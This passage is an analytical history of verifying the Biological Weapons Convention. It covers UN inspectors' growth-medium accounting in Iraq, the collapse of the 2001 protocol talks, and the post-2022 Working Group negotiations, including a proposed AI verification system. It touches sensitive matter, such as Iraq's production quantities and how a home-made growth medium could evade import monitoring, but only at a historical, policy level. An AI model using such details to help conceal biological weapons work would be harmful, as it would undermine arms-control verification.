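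Accounting for growth medium, which is used up in producing biological agents, led Iraq to admit production five weeks before anyone defected. Filling bombs uses no growth medium, so the accounting could not show whether Iraq had weapons. The Commission suspected that it did, but Iraq admitted this only after the defection.

In May and June 1996 the Commission supervised the demolition of Al Hakam and its equipment. It also destroyed 22 tonnes of growth medium collected from several sites.

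### Accounts that balanced too well

Iraq eventually explained the story about the hospitals. It said that in 1991 it had transferred leftover growth medium from Al Hakam to a state drug company, which then drew up papers showing that the missing medium had gone to provinces where there had been riots. If this was true, the missing amount was roughly what the weapons programme had used.

The Commission then tried to balance the whole programme, from growth medium to agents to filled weapons. Its final report appeared in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Adding up Iraq's last declared figures for the four main types of growth medium gives this result:

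| Iraq's declaration | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Bought | 32,160 |
| Used to make agents | 13,213 |
| Spoilt, lost or stolen | 923 |
| Left in 1991 | 18,023 |
| Unexplained | 1 |

Iraq's accounts of its growth medium were implausibly exact, given the war, an evacuation and the destruction of its records. Iraq acknowledged that it had calculated the amount used from its estimates of how much agent it had made. The figure for stock "left in 1991" seemed to come from a 1995 count. Most of the reported losses were of a single ingredient that Iraq said thieves had taken from a school during the war. The Commission had reason to believe that the school had never held any growth medium, and thought Iraq had chosen the size of the claimed loss to bring the balance to zero.

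The Commission also knew of at least 600 kilograms of imports that Iraq had left out. It calculated that at least 2,160 kilograms of the four types remained unaccounted for. This was far less than the 17 tonnes of 1995, but the missing amount of one ingredient was still enough to make more than three times the anthrax that Iraq had declared.

The words "at least" were too strong, however, because the calculation relied on Iraq's figures for use and ordinary waste. If Iraq had wasted more than its officials remembered, the true gap would be smaller. The inspectors' measurements were uncertain too. Many of the drums destroyed in 1996 were already open or wrongly labelled, so for one ingredient the Commission could say only that it had destroyed between 200 and 470 kilograms. It also said it did not know whether Iraq had kept the missing material or used it.

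### The anthrax estimate of 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years, so nobody could investigate the recorded gaps on site. On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but that the Commission estimated it could have made 25,000. The higher figure was an upper estimate of what Iraq could have made from the growth medium it had not accounted for, and nobody had seen the anthrax itself.

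By then a successor body, UNMOVIC, was inspecting Iraq. Its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), completed on 6 March, two weeks before the invasion, found a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had survived. UNMOVIC based this partly on traces of anthrax that inspectors had found at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any. It also had unpublished information suggesting that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more agent in 1991 than it declared. The plant and Al Hakam together could have made that amount in the first half of January 1991, and the growth medium needed was close to an amount that Iraq had reported lost or stolen.

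Iraq claimed that it had destroyed its bulk agent at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC thought Iraq had moved the agent to other sites during the war and was unlikely to have brought it back to a plant that UN inspectors might visit any day. The destruction therefore probably did not happen as Iraq described.

Most of this reasoning was good. The doubt about Iraq's account of the destruction was justified, since Iraqi staff later admitted to the Iraq Survey Group that they had hidden how they moved and destroyed bulk agent in the first half of 1991. But the last step does not follow, because Iraq could have lied about when and where it destroyed the anthrax and still have destroyed it. UNMOVIC itself acknowledged that Iraq might have destroyed it on another date, and asked for proof. It also reported that its inspections had so far found no sign of banned biological work since 1998.

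The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent. It found no evidence of a new weapons programme after 1996. One official had kept some seed stocks, the live samples from which a laboratory can grow more agent, until 2003. Iraq had lowered its declared total of biological bombs to 157, and even with free access to the country, the group could confirm the destruction of only about 132.

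Iraq was largely to blame for the confusion. It broke resolution 687 by destroying the weapons in secret, and in doing so destroyed the best evidence that it had disarmed. Its staff kept lying about the details for years after they had little left to hide, so each new contradiction looked like a sign of hidden weapons. Syria's outstanding issues raise the same difficulty, since a state with poor records and a history of lying may be unable to prove its claims even when they are true.

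The legal burden of proof made the misreading easier. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that the Commission either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. The Commission reasonably refused, because Iraq controlled the evidence and the Security Council had told it to disclose everything. Under that rule, 2,160 missing kilograms were enough to conclude that Iraq had not complied, but whether it had weapons was a question of fact that the burden of proof couldn't settle.

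A material balance is therefore much more useful for disproving a stated purpose than for establishing the real one. The Commission could rule out hospital use because it knew how much hospitals consume. To conclude that the purpose was weapons, it also needed the filters, the false certificates, the attempt to buy anthrax strains and, eventually, Iraq's confession. By 1999 Iraq had already admitted the purpose, and the material balance was meant to show whether anything remained. This required reliable figures for use, waste and destruction, and the inspectors had almost none.

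The method also works only if someone outside the country can count the ingredient. From about 1990 Iraqi scientists worked on making growth medium from local materials, at first to get round the sanctions. One version, made from food-industry by-products, worked well for growing a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq used it to make weapons after 1991. But the head of Iraq's bacterial weapons work admitted that such a medium would have let Iraq escape the monitoring, because inspectors would have had no foreign supplier to ask.

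## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The UN inspectors in Iraq could search almost anywhere because the Security Council had imposed them on a defeated country. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, did not provide for inspectors, and its members have never accepted any. They later negotiated for more than six years over a system of declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in July 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

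### A complaints procedure instead of inspections

The United States gave up its biological weapons before there was a treaty banning them. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a policy review. According to the Office of the Historian, he also told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) because it lumped two separate programmes together. That November President Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether but ruled out only the first use of lethal chemical weapons, so the army kept its chemical weapons for retaliation.

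A treaty would therefore require little change from the United States, and it would hold other countries to a policy that Washington had already adopted alone. In the spring of 1971 Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, explained in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* why the treaty would rely on complaints to the United Nations. He wrote that inspections could work only if they were "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and that biological weapons were of doubtful use anyway. All the agencies involved considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate".

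A weak procedure does not become adequate just because nobody will agree to a stronger one. The weak procedure was tolerable only if a country that cheated would gain little. Moscow had long resisted foreign inspectors. In 1963, a complete ban on nuclear tests had failed largely because the two sides could not agree how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept. But the words "to us" suggest that American officials did not want foreigners in their own laboratories either. Neither the British draft of 1969 nor the Soviet draft of 1971 provided for on-site verification.

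The low value that officials placed on the weapons is harder to assess. Jonathan Tucker, in his book review *Biological Warfare*, argues that Nixon's public message was misleading. Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a massive scale, and defence planners feared that poorer countries would want them as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. But Kissinger also doubted the weapons' value in a confidential memorandum, so his doubts were probably more than propaganda. Perhaps he meant that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, though the Soviet Union, which also had one, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme on record.

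Negotiating over biological and chemical weapons separately made it easier to do without inspectors. Armies still valued gas and held large stocks of it, so the United States would probably have demanded inspections in a treaty covering both. The Soviet Union had demanded a joint treaty, with support from many non-aligned countries. Once it dropped that demand, the drafters could leave inspections to the chemical weapons negotiations, which took another two decades and produced a treaty with inspectors.

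Other treaties of the period included some ways to check compliance. Tuzmukhamedov points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that a treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America created its own agency. But these checks mainly covered countries without nuclear weapons, and neither superpower had to open its military laboratories. The UN General Assembly approved the biological treaty in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

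### Voluntary declarations

At their second review conference, in 1986, the members agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure. This commitment is political and not legally binding. Later conferences expanded the exchange, which covers research laboratories, biological defence programmes, past weapons programmes, vaccine factories and national laws.

By 1993, only 58 of the treaty's more than 130 members had ever taken part in its annual information exchange, and only 12 had done so in all seven rounds, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Participation had grown to roughly half of the members by the early 2020s.

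No official body checks the returns governments submit, so a government can leave out a laboratory, as Russia does with its military sites, without such a body asking about it. The returns are most useful to an analyst who already has other information, because a specific false statement is easier to disprove than an omission.

### Twenty-one ways to check

The 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's germ weapons just as the chemical treaty was nearing completion, and many governments wanted similar checks for biological weapons. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation in the later talks, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the United States blocked negotiations at that year's review conference because it thought no international body could verify the ban. As a compromise, the members asked government experts to study only the scientific and technical side of the question.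 Diplomats called the group VEREX, short for verification experts.

The group met four times in 1992 and 1993. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) describes 21 possible measures, which the first version of the list divided as follows:

- Twelve were off-site. They included reading scientific publications and laws, collecting data on trade and production, requiring declarations, watching from satellites or aircraft, and sampling outside a plant's fence.
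- Nine were on-site. They comprised exchange visits by scientists, six inspection methods (interviews, visual checks, identification of key equipment, audits, sampling and medical examinations), and continuous monitoring by instruments or by resident staff.

The experts judged each measure against the wording of Article I and agreed that none could reliably show a breach by itself. For instance, sampling may identify a bacterium but not the reason for keeping it.

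The group also examined five combinations of measures, such as declarations checked against satellite images and a visual inspection. Some combinations produced better information than the same measures used separately, but the measures' weaknesses could also add up. The group concluded by consensus that some measures would strengthen the treaty.

Ward calls these results "vague and inconclusive", which fairly describes the wording, since governments with opposite views had to approve it. But the finding about combinations was sound. Two years later, the UN Commission exposed Iraq's programme by combining several kinds of evidence, none of which would have been enough alone.

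### Six years of negotiation

The Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought greater openness could still deter some cheating. In September 1994 the convention's members set up a second body, the Ad Hoc Group, to negotiate a legally binding protocol. It worked by consensus, and its mandate reflected each faction's demands.

Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance. Russia wanted definitions and "objective criteria", so it proposed threshold quantities. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted help with biotechnology and fewer export restrictions. It cited Article X, in which the convention's members promise to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

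From 1997 the group worked on a "rolling text" in which square brackets marked disputed wording. The final version still had more than 1,000 pairs of brackets, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022). In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a shorter text with his own compromises.

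Tóth's text would have required each state to declare its most relevant sites: biological defence facilities, high-security laboratories, laboratories working with listed agents, and certain production plants. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, University of Bradford, 2001), the fullest defence of the text, cites national surveys that put the number of declarable sites at about 40 in Italy, 30 to 50 in Canada and 50 in the five Nordic countries together.

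The text provided for several kinds of access:

- Transparency visits to randomly selected sites would encourage accurate declarations. A team of up to four could stay for two days, and no country would receive more than seven such visits a year.
- Clarification visits would deal with a doubtful or missing entry in a declaration, if letters and a meeting had not settled the matter.
- Voluntary visits would offer technical help, for instance with laboratory safety.
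- Investigations would follow an accusation. A field investigation would examine an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, and a facility investigation would examine a suspected weapons site.

Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide and calculated that random visits would reach 3.6 per cent of them a year. That is 90 visits a year, or an average of one per site every 28 years. A declared site that hid weapons work for ten years would have about a 31 per cent chance of receiving at least one visit. The OPCW visits most of the chemical industry even less often.

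### The American case and the replies

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the protocol text, "even with changes" (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The Arms Control Association reported that he would not endorse further negotiations either.

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. Thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, were potentially relevant to the treaty, and their number and locations kept changing. States would declare only a fraction of them, and inspectors would visit only a sample of that fraction. Most visits would go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely to cheat. American officials had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would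 not give accurate or complete information.

Pearson and colleagues replied that the drafters had chosen the most relevant sites for declaration, rather than picking them at random. A government that misused one of these sites would always risk being exposed by a visit or an inconsistency in its paperwork. They also accused the United States of comparing the protocol with perfect verification, when the real alternative was a treaty with patchy voluntary returns and no visits. If the declarations were incomplete, the United States was partly responsible, because it had successfully argued for covering fewer defence laboratories and production plants.

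The comparison with the existing treaty is their best point, but they weaken their case by saying that the group's mandate did not mention uncovering illicit activity and that a state planning to cheat would probably not join the protocol. If so, most visits would go to governments with nothing to hide. Mahley was probably right that a careful cheat would use a small undeclared laboratory. But the protocol would still have had some value, because such a government would lose the use of large civilian sites, which the Soviet and Iraqi programmes had both relied on for cover.

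The United States objected about defence secrets partly because it had the most extensive biological defence programme of any country in the talks, and so had the most to disclose. Mahley argued that no set of rules could solve the problem, because leaving some defence work out of the declarations would let a cheating country use the same exclusions to hide weapons work, while including everything would reveal too much about American defences.

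Pearson and colleagues answered that the text did not require states to reveal vulnerabilities or any national security information, and that other countries with defence programmes had accepted it. Mahley did not identify the provisions that worried him, so outsiders could not judge the risk. Six weeks later the New York Times disclosed the secret projects Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson. It is unclear whether the protocol would have required the United States to declare all three. But the projects were an obvious reason for officials who knew of them to dislike questions from foreign inspectors, and for other governments to want such questions asked.

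Mahley also said the visits would endanger trade secrets. A biotechnology plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is more efficient than its rivals. A company might have to hide a great deal, and visitors might still work out what it hid. Hiding so much could make an innocent company look guilty, and a rival could exploit that by making false allegations.

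There was more evidence on this question than on the others. The VEREX experts had heard about two early trials, one run by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and the other by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the visits had not compromised commercial secrets. Between 1996 and 2000, governments including Australia, Germany, Iran and Switzerland submitted 11 more papers on practice visits. Most of these visits were to vaccine, drug or other industrial sites, and two, in Spain and Australia, were to defence facilities. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had not lost sensitive information through chemical inspections, and that he was confident of protecting biological sites equally well by the time a protocol was ready.

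The trials make the fear of losing secrets look exaggerated, but some risk remains. Governments that organise a practice visit can choose a willing company and a friendly team, whereas a real team might include someone who works for a competitor or an intelligence service. Pearson and colleagues also note that the US Food and Drug Administration makes about 22,000 inspections a year, so seven more would hardly matter. That answers the complaint about burden but not the one about secrecy, because the agency's inspectors are American officials subject to American law. The trials also do not address Mahley's first argument, because a visit can protect an honest company's secrets and still fail to detect a weapons programme that the hosts are determined to hide.

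American policy had changed. In 1994 the United States had proposed a legally binding regime with short-notice access to commercial and government sites, and in 1998 it had joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. Ward explains that officials were divided throughout. One faction wanted something close to the chemical treaty, while another thought that treaty was the wrong model and wanted a much smaller protocol with a strong right to investigate accusations. The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, wanted neither version of Tóth's approach.

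Some experienced Americans disagreed with the new policy. James Leonard, the chief American negotiator of the original treaty, acknowledged the protocol's imperfections but argued that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it, according to a government summary of a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection (published with the testimony of Mahley, 2001, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

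### Would the talks have succeeded anyway?

Many governments blamed the United States for the collapse. Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because several other governments had demands that the West could not accept.

Russia at first wanted investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it has a veto. It later proposed barring evidence from defectors. It also opposed any right to investigate suspicious outbreaks of disease. When the Americans objected that excluding such investigations would have kept inspectors away from Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation repeated the old claim that tainted meat had caused the outbreak there, despite Yeltsin's admission. China joined Russia in asking Tóth to delete outbreak investigations from the text. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds.

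Export controls were another obstacle. Iran, India, Pakistan and China had led efforts to abolish the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mostly Western countries coordinate their restrictions on dual-use exports. A supplier that refused a sale might have had to justify the refusal to an independent panel, perhaps by revealing intelligence. Iran said there would be no protocol unless the members resolved the issue. Mahley complained about these demands too, although Tóth had left them out of his chairman's text. Pearson and colleagues fairly object that the demands were a reason to reject other countries' proposals, not Tóth's text.

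They also report that, by the morning of the American speech, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states active in the talks had supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision, but this did not mean that they accepted its contents. Revill and colleagues note that China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had asked in May to return to the rolling text. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked an agreement.

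Ward is defending his own delegation and sometimes infers motives he cannot prove, but most of the demands he describes appear in the negotiating papers. He may well be right that the talks were heading for failure. Still, a chairman's compromise had rescued the negotiations on both the chemical treaty and the nuclear test ban after similar complaints. Some of the objectors might have given way if they had faced the blame for stopping an agreement that everyone else wanted, but the American rejection meant they never had to choose.

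### Why chemistry was easier

Tóth's text borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Mahley called that model "seriously flawed" for biology. The main differences are these:

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for a major attack | Usually tonnes | A few kilograms could be enough, according to Ward |
| Production space | Usually an industrial plant | Possibly a single room |
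| Cleaning up | Residues can persist in equipment, drains and soil | Ordinary makers sterilise equipment routinely, though traces can survive |
| Sites | About 5,000 open to routine inspection | About 2,500 to be declared under the draft, out of a far larger number with some relevant capability |
| Secrets at risk | Production methods, customers and output | The same, plus valuable living strains |
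| Industry's attitude | Helped to write the rules | Strongly opposed routine inspections in the United States |

The difference in scale matters most for verification, because a material balance is of little use for small amounts of an agent that can be regrown. Ward adds that a state no longer needs a stockpile, because it could keep starter cultures and take over a legitimate factory once it decided to attack. It might then have a weapon within days, and inspectors would find almost nothing before that decision.

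Removing evidence of weapons production is easier in biology than in chemistry, partly because cleaning is routine. Vaccine makers sterilise their equipment to keep one batch from contaminating the next, so a spotless fermenter isn't suspicious. But cleaning can still leave evidence behind, as it did at Iraq's vaccine plant, where traces of anthrax remained.

Both sides overstated the contrast in the number of sites. The chemical treaty exempts small producers, and most sites can wait decades for a visit, so Mahley exaggerated when he said it had achieved "universal declaration" of the relevant plants, with regular visits to each. Pearson and colleagues were also wrong to say that plants which could make scheduled chemicals but do not are never declared or inspected. The treaty has a fourth class of sites because some of those plants could switch to making such chemicals.

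Drug companies had non-technical reasons to resist inspections. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, thought chemical companies had accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over their role in chemical warfare. Drug companies felt no such guilt. They also thought they had more to lose, since a competitor that obtained a few cells of a valuable strain could in principle grow its own supply. The Russian visits to Pfizer had already alarmed American firms.

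### What was impossible and what governments refused

Critics of the protocol demanded some things that no inspectorate could have done. Nobody could have listed every laboratory capable of growing a dangerous germ, or ruled out a hidden one the size of a single room. Even with full access to a defence laboratory, inspectors might have disagreed about whether an experiment was defensive.

Investigating a suspicious outbreak was technically feasible, as Matthew Meselson's team had shown at Sverdlovsk 13 years after the outbreak there. Russia and China opposed the power to investigate outbreaks for political reasons, although it depended less on finding a secret laboratory than any other part of the draft protocol.

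Visits to large declared sites were feasible too, as the British and American teams had shown at Biopreparat's institutes. Such visits could not have proved that a country had no weapons, but they would have made it riskier to hide a programme on an industrial scale. The United States made a political judgement that this benefit did not justify the risk to its defence and commercial secrets. Most of its allies considered the same text and disagreed.

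The Kissinger memorandum of 1971 had also combined a technical claim with a political one. Light inspections would indeed have missed a great deal. No one knows whether heavy ones would have worked, because neither superpower wanted to be subject to them. After 2001 the members set verification aside for two decades, until their 2022 review conference created a working group. The conference's president, quoted by Dando and Whitby (2024), said that "no issue would be off the table" there.

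## Negotiations since 2022 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention

In 2022 Russia became the first state to use both complaint procedures in the Biological Weapons Convention. It accused Ukraine and the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and neither procedure produced a finding. Weeks after the second failed, the treaty's members agreed to discuss verification again. By August 2026 they had provisionally agreed on most of a long report, but the report would set up only further talks on verification, not inspections.

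### Russia's complaints about Ukraine

The laboratories mostly belonged to Ukraine's health and veterinary services. Since 2005 the US Defense Department had paid for better security, equipment and training at some of them, under a programme that began as an effort to secure what remained of the Soviet weapons complex. The Pentagon said it had supported 46 Ukrainian sites. Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia said that captured documents showed research on biological weapons there. It pointed to collections of dangerous germs, studies of diseases carried by migrating birds, and an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes.

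Most of this evidence fits ordinary public health work at least as well. A laboratory that diagnoses anthrax or cholera needs reference samples, and many countries test wild birds because they can bring in avian flu. A patent does not show that anyone built the device. Still, the money came from a defence ministry, which made it easier for Russia to present the work as military.

Russia began by using Article V, under which members promise to consult one another, and called a formal meeting in Geneva in September 2022. It was the second such meeting in the treaty's history. Cuba called the first in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions, but Russia was not satisfied, and the meeting ended without agreement.

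In October 2022 Russia complained to the UN Security Council under Article VI, which no state had done before, and proposed that a commission of the Council's 15 members investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

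Russia's case against Ukraine and the United States was weak, but no neutral team ever investigated it. UN officials told the UN Security Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Russia's proposed commission would hardly have been neutral, because Russia and the United States both sat on the Council. Routine visits before the war might have helped Ukraine most, since it could have answered the accusation with inspectors' reports.

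The quarrel continued at the Ninth Review Conference, which opened later that November. According to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, the allegations prevented agreement on the usual article-by-article review of the treaty. The members did agree to set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention.

### The Working Group

The BWC Working Group's instructions, reprinted in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), are to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". They cover seven topics: international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries that suffer an attack, and institutions and finance. Every state party may take part, and any one of them can block the group's report because it works by consensus. The report then goes to the Tenth Review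 Conference in 2027, which can decide what to do with it.

The instructions also state that the new group does not replace the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, whose negotiations collapsed in 2001, so those negotiations could formally still resume. This clause allowed governments that still wanted the old protocol to accept a new process without conceding that the old one was over.

The conference gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but the group missed that date. CBW Events (2025), a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, recounts that delegates had just reached page 21 of the chairman's 29-page draft when the December 2025 session ended. They met for an extra week in February 2026 and shortened the August session to make room for it.

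The chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has used colours to track progress. Green marks wording that delegations have accepted in a formal session, and yellow marks wording accepted only in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the combined green and yellow share rose from roughly 60 per cent to 75 per cent during the February session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts it at 93.5 per cent by the end of the August session.

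These percentages overstate how close the report was to completion, because they measure the amount of text and delegates settled the easier paragraphs first. Even green text is provisional, because no state is bound by any paragraph until all states accept the whole report. On the first day in August, several delegations refused to confirm wording that they had accepted informally, and Ambassador Meyer asked what the point was of sending diplomats to informal consultations.

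### What the draft would create

The draft would set up a science advisory mechanism with two main bodies. A Review Group would be open to experts from all states parties, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 members would do more concentrated work. Temporary groups could study particular topics, normally at 60 days' notice. The experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. In August delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to the states parties every year and that each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

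The mechanism could advise but not investigate. It would still fill a gap, because the convention has no standing body like the OPCW's scientific advisers, who supplied the technical case for restricting aerosolised anaesthetics. A shared assessment of what a new method of growing viruses makes possible, for example, would also give verification talks a better starting point than conflicting national papers.

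A second mechanism would help states use biology for peaceful purposes, as Article X of the treaty provides. A small steering group would oversee it, a larger advisory group would discuss needs and obstacles, and a trust fund of voluntary contributions would pay for projects. Many developing countries regard this mechanism as their main benefit from the negotiations. Delegates have therefore kept the texts on the two mechanisms closely parallel, moving paragraphs so that the layouts match.

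For compliance and verification, the draft would create only an open-ended working group, which any state party may join. The group would discuss measures for visiting laboratories, requiring declarations and deciding whether a state had broken the treaty, and would recommend some of them by consensus. It could not carry out any of these measures itself.

The October 2025 version gave the forum a broad agenda that included inspections and off-site methods, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate accusations, and possibly a permanent organisation. The draft also encouraged states to run practice visits with industry and report the results, as governments did in the 1990s. In August the delegates replaced two disputed items with three based on Article I: prohibited activities, agents and toxins including their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The forum would therefore have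 to discuss how to check types, quantities and purposes, which is the central difficulty of the treaty. CBW Events observes that diplomats rarely mention the general-purpose criterion directly, even though analysts consider it essential to judging compliance.

Under the October 2025 text, the verification forum would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless states called a special conference earlier. Without a special conference, governments would first consider its recommendations 31 years after the old protocol failed, and a binding agreement would then need ratification. Ambassador Meyer suggested in August that the 2027 conference might put some parts of the report into effect immediately, but these could not include inspections because nobody has designed them yet.

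The same draft would have increased the staff of the convention's secretariat in Geneva from four to seven. In February delegates accepted the paragraph on expanding the secretariat but left the numbers blank. A unit of that size can organise meetings, run databases and help states fill in their forms, but it cannot verify compliance.

### Where the states disagree

Delegations are again disputing the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which every member accepted in 2022. In August the United States raised questions about including it in the verification forum's mandate. Other delegations take the opposite view, that no effective verification system can be voluntary. A third position is that an effective system needs a binding core but could have voluntary additions. This seems right for biology. Voluntary practice visits can teach governments much about inspection methods, but a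 state running a secret programme will not volunteer for them.

The United States also wanted the forum to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy or convert any they have. Some states want verification to cover "all provisions", which for them includes checking whether rich countries share technology under Article X. Others pointed out that the treaty contains further prohibitions, such as the Article III ban on helping anyone else acquire these weapons. The August wording based on Article I is a compromise in this dispute.

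India asked for text requiring any verification arrangement to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". The request is consistent with its long-standing objection to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Even under equal rules, random visits to declared sites would fall mostly on countries with large biotechnology industries, as the United States complained in 2001. Directing visits to the countries that arouse the most suspicion might catch more cheating, but those countries would call it discrimination.

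Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections to the direction of the talks. CBW Events reports that their ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including this one. The two countries' concerns overlap, but Iran has concentrated on export controls and Article X, while Russia insists on consensus and opposes letting the members' annual meetings make decisions.

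The dispute over annual meetings matters because the five-yearly Review Conferences often end without full agreement. If only a Review Conference could appoint the science committee and one government blocked the appointments, the committee might not exist for another five years. At the plenary on 21 August, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Russia accepted a paragraph on replacing committee members except for the words that would have given the annual meeting a role.

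Russia's 2022 complaint has also affected the negotiations. During discussions of the annual information exchange, its delegation pressed for wording that would keep under consideration its proposal that states report on military laboratories they run abroad, which would apply mainly to the United States. The proposal is reasonable in itself, since a government could otherwise place sensitive work in a country that discloses little in its own returns. But Russia is badly placed to make it, because it refused to open its own military institutes to British and American experts in the 1990s.

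American objections held up several other paragraphs in August. Only the United States opposed letting donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union, contribute to the cooperation fund. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute separately if the EU could not. The United States was also the only delegation that did not agree to a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. Iran and Russia were therefore not the only states responsible for the delay, although CBW Events found that the vast majority of delegates it spoke with supported the overall package.

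### Export controls and the buyer's purpose

The longest-running dispute is over trade. A fermenter can be used to make vaccines or weapons, so the exporter's government has to judge the buyer's purpose before granting an export licence. Importing countries complain that exporters deny them equipment for legitimate uses on mere suspicion. Exporting countries reply that the decision is theirs and that the treaty forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons.

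India and Norway led small-group talks on the subject in August, borrowing much of their text from earlier Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. At the plenary on 20 August (United Nations, 2026), the United States proposed a paragraph describing national controls on transfers as important for preventing proliferation. Belarus asked who would decide which measures served that aim. China wanted national rules to be consistent with Article X in particular, and Iran wanted the text to mention export control regimes.

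The next day, delegations argued over whether to add a reference to Article X after a general reference to the convention. The United States, France, Germany and Japan thought that singling out one article diminished the others. Iran, Cuba and Belarus replied that the paragraph belonged to the section on cooperation, so naming the relevant article was natural. The addition would have almost no legal effect, since consistency with the whole convention already includes consistency with Article X, but each side expected the other to cite the wording in future disputes over refused licences.

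Delegates accepted two parts of the India-Norway text. One recalls what earlier conferences agreed about restrictions on transfers, and the other urges states not to hamper economic development or cooperation in biology "for peaceful purposes". The draft originally referred to purposes "not prohibited under this Convention". Cuba asked for the change, and Meyer initially resisted it, arguing that one country's peaceful purpose might not be another's. The treaty has had this problem since 1972, but Article I itself uses the word "peaceful", and the delegates adopted Cuba's wording.

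*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group in Washington, found measurable progress on the science mechanism but listed transfer controls among the issues that remained deeply contested. The two issues are linked because a government that makes concessions on one wants to know what it will get on the other.

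### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a change of tone for the United States, which had rejected the 2001 protocol as unable to catch cheats. Trump did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen after it raised an alarm.

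The negotiating record since then adds little detail. The October 2025 draft, issued eight days after the speech, does not include such a system. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session do not mention one. The only working paper submitted by the time that session opened was from Iran and concerned attacks against medical and biological facilities.

The proposal could mean at least two things. The more modest version is software that searches scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and national declarations for inconsistencies. Governments could build this without anyone's permission, but it would miss anything that is not public. For example, the supplier records that exposed Iraq's purchases of growth medium were confidential.

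A more ambitious version would analyse data from inside laboratories and factories. Collecting sensor readings, samples or production records would require the kind of access that governments refused in 2001. States would also want to know who had trained the software and whether it sent commercial secrets abroad. American resistance to the words "legally-binding" makes this version harder to achieve, because a voluntary system would receive data only from willing states.

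Either version would produce false alarms. Suppose that software reviewed 2,500 declared sites a year, the number expected under the old protocol, and wrongly flagged one compliant site in a hundred. That would give about 25 false alarms a year, quite possibly with no real violation among the flagged sites. Developers would also have few confirmed secret programmes on which to train the software. Inspectors would still have to visit the flagged sites to find out what was happening, so the software could help them choose where to go but could not replace them.

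### Tools now under development

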